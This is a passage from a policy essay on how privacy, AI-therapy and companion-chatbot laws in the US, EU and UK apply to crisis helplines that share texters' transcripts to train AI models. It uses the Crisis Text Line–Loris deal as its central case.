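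Some states have gone further than federal law. Washington's My Health My Data Act, in force since 2024, covers mental health information and has no exemption for charities. An organisation needs one consent to collect data beyond what its service requires, another to share it, and a signed authorisation to sell it. Individuals can sue over violations. The act doesn't apply to de-identified data, provided the holder publicly promises not to re-identify anyone and binds recipients by contract to the same promise. It would therefore mainly protect Washington texters whose transcripts were poorly de-identified.

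### Orders to delete a model

The FTC has sometimes made companies destroy models as well as data. The photo app Everalbum had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition and misled some customers about when it applied the technology. In a 2021 settlement, it agreed to delete the models and algorithms it had built with the pictures. WW International (formerly Weight Watchers) accepted a similar order in March 2022, the same month Carr asked the FTC to investigate Crisis Text Line. WW's app Kurbo had collected children's data without proper parental permission, and the company paid $1.5 million and agreed to delete the algorithms it had developed with that data.

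These orders remove the main reason to break the rules, because a company can't keep the model it gained by breaking them. But they are settlements, reached case by case and often years after the training. They also depend on a legal violation, and a regulator might not find one if the helpline's terms allowed sharing "for any reason" and the company kept its own promises.

### European and British law

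The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to special categories of data, including information about someone's health. The EU's highest court reads "health" broadly. In 2024 it held that an online order for pharmacy-only medicines counted as health data, even without a prescription. A text saying that somebody wants to die is plainly health data too.

An organisation that uses such data needs an ordinary legal basis and must also meet one of a short list of special conditions, such as explicit consent or scientific research with legal safeguards. A company's "legitimate interests" can be an ordinary basis but aren't one of the special conditions, so a commercial developer can't rely on them alone to train a model on identifiable crisis conversations. Britain kept most of this law after leaving the EU.

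Data protection law doesn't apply to truly anonymous data, so developers have a strong reason to call their data anonymous. The test is whether anyone could identify the person by means "reasonably likely" to be used, considering cost, time and the available technology. The UK regulator suggests imagining a motivated intruder, a competent person with internet access but no special expertise. That intruder is much more capable when language models can search the web for a person's identity for a few dollars, so a transcript that passed the test in 2018 could fail it now.

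Whether data is personal can also depend on who holds it. In September 2025, in a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the EU's bank resolution board, the court held that coded data may be personal for the organisation with the key and anonymous for a recipient that has no realistic way to identify anyone. That helps companies that receive well-scrubbed transcripts. But the court also held that the duty to tell people who will receive their data is judged from the position of the organisation collecting it, at the time of collection. A helpline that can still link a transcript to Leah should therefore have told her about the company, even if the company could never identify her.

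The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, issued an opinion on trained models in December 2024. Under the opinion, a model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training set, or get that data by accident through ordinary questions. A model does not qualify merely because it contains numbers instead of text. The developer needs evidence, such as the results of extraction tests.

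The Board also considered models that a developer had trained unlawfully. If such a model still contains personal data, a regulator can order changes or, in serious cases, erasure. Another company that deploys it should check how the developer obtained the data. If the model is truly anonymous, the earlier violation doesn't normally make its later use unlawful, although the regulator can still punish the developer. The opinion didn't examine the special rules for health data in any detail, although helplines need guidance on them.

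### One transfer under both systems

Suppose Leah's helpline licenses 200,000 scrubbed transcripts, including hers, to a company that wants to train an automated responder. The software has removed her name and phone number but left in the diving injury, the factory closure and the move.

| Question | Helpline in the United States | Helpline in the EU or UK |
|---|---|---|
| Does health privacy law apply to the helpline? | HIPAA probably doesn't; some state laws may | Yes, data protection law applies to charities too |
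| Is Leah's scrubbed transcript still protected? | Often not, though her story might fail a state or HIPAA test | Yes, if someone could realistically identify her from the story |
| What does the helpline need first? | Terms that permit sharing, plus a contract against re-identification in some states | A legal basis, a special condition such as explicit consent, and notice of who receives the data |
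| Does anyone review the plan? | Often nobody outside the two organisations | The helpline must assess the risks, and consult the regulator if it can't reduce a high risk |
| Does the law reach the trained model? | Mainly if a regulator proves wrongdoing | Yes, unless the chance of extracting personal data is insignificant |

The American helpline could probably complete the deal this month. The European one would have to prove that the transcripts were anonymous or get explicit consent. A link in an automatic reply wouldn't count as explicit consent. Research could be a third route, but a company building a product would struggle to qualify. If the company were American, the European helpline would also have to follow the rules on sending personal data abroad.

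European law is clearly better for Leah on paper. In practice, much depends on whether the helpline honestly assesses if its transcripts are anonymous, because a regulator may never see a transfer of data that both sides have labelled anonymous.

### Laws against AI therapists

Illinois was the first large state to restrict AI therapy, in August 2025. Under its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, only licensed professionals may offer therapy to the public. They may use AI for paperwork and similar support, but may not let it talk therapeutically with clients or make independent decisions about treatment. Each violation can cost up to $10,000. The act defines therapy as services to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental health, which might be broad enough to cover an automated crisis responder. It exempts peer support, but defines this as help from individuals with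 lived experience, which a model does not have.

California nearly adopted a similar law with the same name. The bill, SB 903, passed the Senate 40–0 and the Assembly 74–1, but the governor vetoed it on 30 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). The final text would have stopped providers from using AI to record or transcribe therapy without the client's consent, and agreeing to broad terms of use wouldn't have counted as consent (GovBuddy, *SB 903*, 2026). That is a much higher standard than treating texters as having consented because they started a conversation.

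The bill would have done less for helplines than its title suggests. It defined psychotherapy as diagnosing or treating a disorder, which helpline volunteers don't do. On training data, it would only have required companies to follow existing laws. A serious argument against a broad ban is that it would protect people from bad software without giving them a therapist. The bill's sponsor noted in a press release from Senator Steve Padilla's office, *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers.

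Narrower laws target misleading claims. Since January 2026, California has restricted titles and phrases that imply an AI product is a licensed health professional. In 2025, Nevada banned providers from claiming that their AI can deliver mental health care. A Utah law from the same year allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI, and it limits the sale and sharing of what users type. That limit may be the most useful part for people in crisis, because most of the other laws regulate the conversation but not what the company does with it later.

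### Laws on companion chatbots

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. Operators must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service. They must also tell users that they aren't talking to a human, at the start and at least every three hours in a long conversation. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

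California's SB 243 imposes similar duties, which *Companion chatbots* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) summarises. An operator can't offer a companion chatbot without a published protocol for preventing suicidal content and referring people to crisis services. It must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might be misled. From July 2027 it must report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

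Neither law requires the referral to work, so an operator could comply by having its chatbot display a number and changing nothing else. A later California law, SB 1119, goes further for children. Operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). The law is officially called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, and OpenAI supported it even though his parents were suing the company.

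The signed text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), is more flexible. An operator that finds a credible and imminent threat can notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, or give the child a direct way to connect with 988 or a similar line. It may notify the parent only if doing so wouldn't put the child at risk of serious harm, and it has to tell the child. This choice is sensible because some of the children in most danger are afraid of a parent, but an operator could comply by adding a button to contact a crisis line, even if no child uses it.

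Most of the duties begin on 1 July 2027. Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, the operator must assess the risks to children and name the public benchmarks it consulted. If it used only public benchmarks, it must explain why. Independent auditors will check compliance. These rules would at least have covered the type of change that Cass made to Tessa, if a company had made it to a companion chatbot for children in California.

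SB 1119 deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, including the reminder every three hours to take a break. If the deletion takes effect in 2027 on the usual 1 January date for California laws, those duties will lapse six months before their replacements begin.

California's definition covers AI that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, so whether it covers a helpline's responder may depend on whether the responder retains information about texters between conversations. Adam's Law has no general exemption for charities. By default, children would have to stop after an hour in one session, and only a parent could change that limit. The limit is designed to prevent dependence, but it could cut off a seventeen-year-old in the middle of a crisis, so lawmakers should write a separate rule for crisis services.

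Adam's Law also requires operators to keep some conversations about self-harm for at least three years, including after they have notified a parent. These records could help a family or a court find out what went wrong, but they would also preserve conversations that a child might badly want to delete.

### What happened to the 20-minute pause

California also considered a bill, AB 1988, that would require companion chatbots to pause some conversations. Under the February 2026 version, summarised by BillTrack50 (2026), a chatbot that detected a user's intention to harm themselves or others would first encourage the user to seek human help. If the user repeated or escalated the statement, the chatbot would stop replying for 20 minutes and display the 988 line's contact details. Didi Hirsch Mental Health Services, a crisis care provider, sponsored the bill (California Board of Behavioral Sciences,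 *Companion Chatbots*, 2026).

GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026) shows that an April amendment replaced the 20-minute pause with one that would begin after a second such statement within 72 hours and continue until a human moderator had reviewed the conversation. The bill passed the Assembly, but its author cancelled three Senate committee hearings in June. Helms's *Legislative Update* (2026), a memo to the state board that licenses therapists, confirms that the bill died in committee, so California has no mandatory pause.

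The proposed pause had some merit because suicidal impulses can pass quickly. The bill's supporters wanted to interrupt users' brooding and encourage them to call a counsellor. But silence can feel like abandonment, and nobody had shown that a pause would lead more people to call. Users could also switch to another chatbot within seconds.

The amended version provided for human attention but set no deadline, so a pause could have lasted all night. The licensing board also asked for moderators to receive training, which the bill didn't require. If a company had to review 10,000 pauses a week at 15 minutes each, it would need 2,500 hours of work, or about 63 full-time moderators, before allowing for busy nights. A better rule would require that a short, supportive reply stay available while the person waits, and would set a maximum time for a human to answer.

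### Medical device rules, lawsuits and pending bills

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression probably qualifies, but a similar one described as a supportive friend may not, even if suicidal people use both. The FDA's advisers met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health, none of which the agency had authorised by then. They considered an AI therapist for depression and the risk that it would miss suicidal thoughts. A helpline planning an automated responder should ask the FDA early whether the product is a medical device, because calling it "support" won't decide that if the helpline also claims that it prevents suicide.

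Lawsuits have served as regulation where legislators haven't acted. After a 14-year-old Florida boy died in 2024, his mother sued Character.AI, whose chatbot he had confided in. In 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed, including claims that the app was a defective product. The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026. Cases like this give developers a strong reason to improve their safeguards, and they can make internal documents public. But a settlement sets no standard for other companies, and a lawsuit helps only after someone has been harmed. A small charity might also abandon a useful tool because it couldn't afford a lawsuit.

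Federal action has been slower. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test companion chatbots and protect children. The next month, senators introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027. California's legislative session has ended, so supporters of a pause or a therapy law there need new bills.

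### Which measures would have changed the Loris deal?

Helplines could adopt any of the following measures without waiting for legislation, and funders could make them a condition of a grant.

| Measure | Likely effect on the Loris deal |
|---|---|
| Purpose limits that new leaders can't lift from old conversations | Loris couldn't have used messages that people sent under the "never" promise |
| No commercial licence without separate consent | Loris would have received only the transcripts of people who agreed |
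| An independent data board with a veto | It would probably have blocked the deal, since the research programme already excluded profit-making projects |
| A public register of recipients | The sharing could have become widely known in 2018 instead of 2022 |
| A contract that covers trained models | The deal could have gone ahead, but Loris would have had to delete or retrain its models when it ended |
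| Seats for former texters and volunteers | The board might have heard the main objections before it voted |
| Incident reporting | Little, because the board had approved the sharing |
| A human always reachable | None, because this protects people who talk to an automated responder |

A purpose limit needs to be harder to change than a web page. Changes to Crisis Text Line's current policy still take effect as soon as the organisation posts them. A helpline could instead put the limit in its governing documents and attach it to each transcript, so that a later policy applies only to later conversations. But nobody can foresee every good use, and a limit set in 2013 might have ruled out a valuable study in 2026. The helpline can therefore allow exceptions if an outside board approves them and the helpline publishes them.

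Loris shows why the limit also needs enforcement. By boyd's account, the agreement allowed access "solely to build models for training that would improve mental health more broadly". Loris ended up selling customer service software, so either Crisis Text Line interpreted those words very broadly or nobody enforced them.

Separate consent for commercial use is the simplest measure to defend, but it needs a clear definition of "commercial". Nearly every helpline relies on companies to store its messages, and asking Leah's permission for each company would be pointless. A supplier that handles transcripts only on the helpline's instructions shouldn't need separate consent, but a company that uses them to build something of its own should need her explicit agreement. So should a non-profit building a product, since its tax status makes no difference to her.

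An independent board could stop a bad deal that consent forms allowed and lawyers had approved. Eysenbach argues that its members should have no stake in the organisation's success. They also need to see every proposal, and Crisis Text Line's committee apparently never saw the one for Loris. An outside body could appoint the board's members for fixed terms, so that a chief executive couldn't replace anyone who said no. A cautious board might block improvements that help people, such as a better triage model, so its veto should cover outside sharing and new purposes but not routine work. It should also have to decide by a deadline and publish its reasons.

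A public register would take little work to keep. The entry for Loris would have needed only one line, with the company's name, the date, "transcripts and issue tags", "customer service software" and "used to train models". Companies may fairly object that an entry would reveal their plans in the few months before a product launch, but that doesn't justify four years of secrecy. A register is only useful if somebody reads it, which is one reason to give former texters and volunteers seats on the data board. Two representatives can be outvoted, but they can still ask for the published decision to include their objections.

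Contracts should cover any model trained on the transcripts, as well as any second model trained on the first one's output. Otherwise, a company could train a copy and delete the original. The contract should name the permitted product, allow inspections, and require the helpline's approval before the model passes to a buyer. An approval clause could have given Crisis Text Line a say when Contentsquare bought Loris. A company will reasonably resist building a business on a model that a charity can withdraw at any time, so the parties could limit compulsory deletion to serious breaches, unapproved uses and changes of ownership. If the company still refuses, the helpline shouldn't share the transcripts.

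Incident reports should describe failures and near misses, such as an alert that reached nobody, and helplines should share them with each other. California's new rules are a modest start. Adam's Law requires a way for outsiders to report dangers to the operator. An earlier draft would also have let outsiders read other people's reports, which would have made patterns easier to spot. Raw incident counts can mislead, because a service that looks hard for failures will find more. Reports can also expose the person in crisis, so they should describe the failure without reproducing the conversation.

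A promise that a human is always reachable means little without a time limit and enough staff. Suppose an automated responder handles 1,000 conversations an hour and passes 5% of them, or 50, to counsellors. If each takes 40 minutes, about 33 counsellors will be busy at any moment (50 × 40/60), and the service will need more for peaks. Staffing at this level would greatly reduce the savings from automation, and some small services couldn't afford it. They could share a pool of counsellors or use the model for narrower tasks.

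### What helpline associations advise

Helplines have little formal guidance to follow. Tacklit's *AI in Crisis Helplines* (2026) describes a panel on AI that the International Association for Suicide Prevention hosted in May 2026. Tacklit sells software to mental health services, and its co-founder was one of the two speakers. He proposed judging risk by whether the AI talks to the public, whether humans supervise it, and how severe the person's condition is. The other speaker was from Lines for Life, which answers 988 calls in Oregon. Lines for Life uses AI to simulate callers when recruiting and to help supervisors review conversations, and is exploring its use for training.

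The three questions are a reasonable way to rank uses by risk, with an unsupervised responder for suicidal people at the top. But they leave out where the training data came from. A simulated caller would count as low risk even if its developers had trained it on children's transcripts without asking for consent. The American Psychological Association's 2025 advisory on chatbots and wellness apps is more cautious about the technology and warns people not to rely on it in place of professional care. The advisory is mainly for users, developers and policymakers, so it doesn't cover how a helpline should write a data contract. An association of helplines could help a lot by publishing a standard contract.

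### The funding argument

Helplines have one serious objection to all these limits: they need money to run the service. Crisis Text Line's *Your Digital Rights* (2023) states, "Offering a free service requires funding." Grants run out and donors prefer new projects, so a helpline that turns down other income may have to close. If a licence for old transcripts pays for more counsellors, refusing it could leave people in danger without an answer. Eysenbach expects more non-profits to create companies or hold shares in them as demand for data grows.

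Suppose a licence brings in $1 million a year and each extra conversation costs $20, so the income pays for 50,000 more conversations. Crisis Text Line had about 1.5 million conversations in 2025. If news of the licence put off just 4% of the people who would have used the service, about 60,000 conversations would never happen. The licence income, the cost per conversation and the 4% are invented, and some of the people put off might find help elsewhere. But a helpline depends on trust, and even a small loss of it could prevent more conversations than the income would fund.

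Helplines also have better potential sources of money, starting with the technology companies that refer people to them. New York and California now require chatbot operators to make such referrals, which could send more people to crisis lines, but the laws don't require the operators to pay for the counsellors who answer. Legislators could add a fee based on each company's number of users. Many states already have a model for this, since federal law lets them charge phone customers a small fee to support 988. A helpline could also sell training to employers without giving anyone its transcripts.
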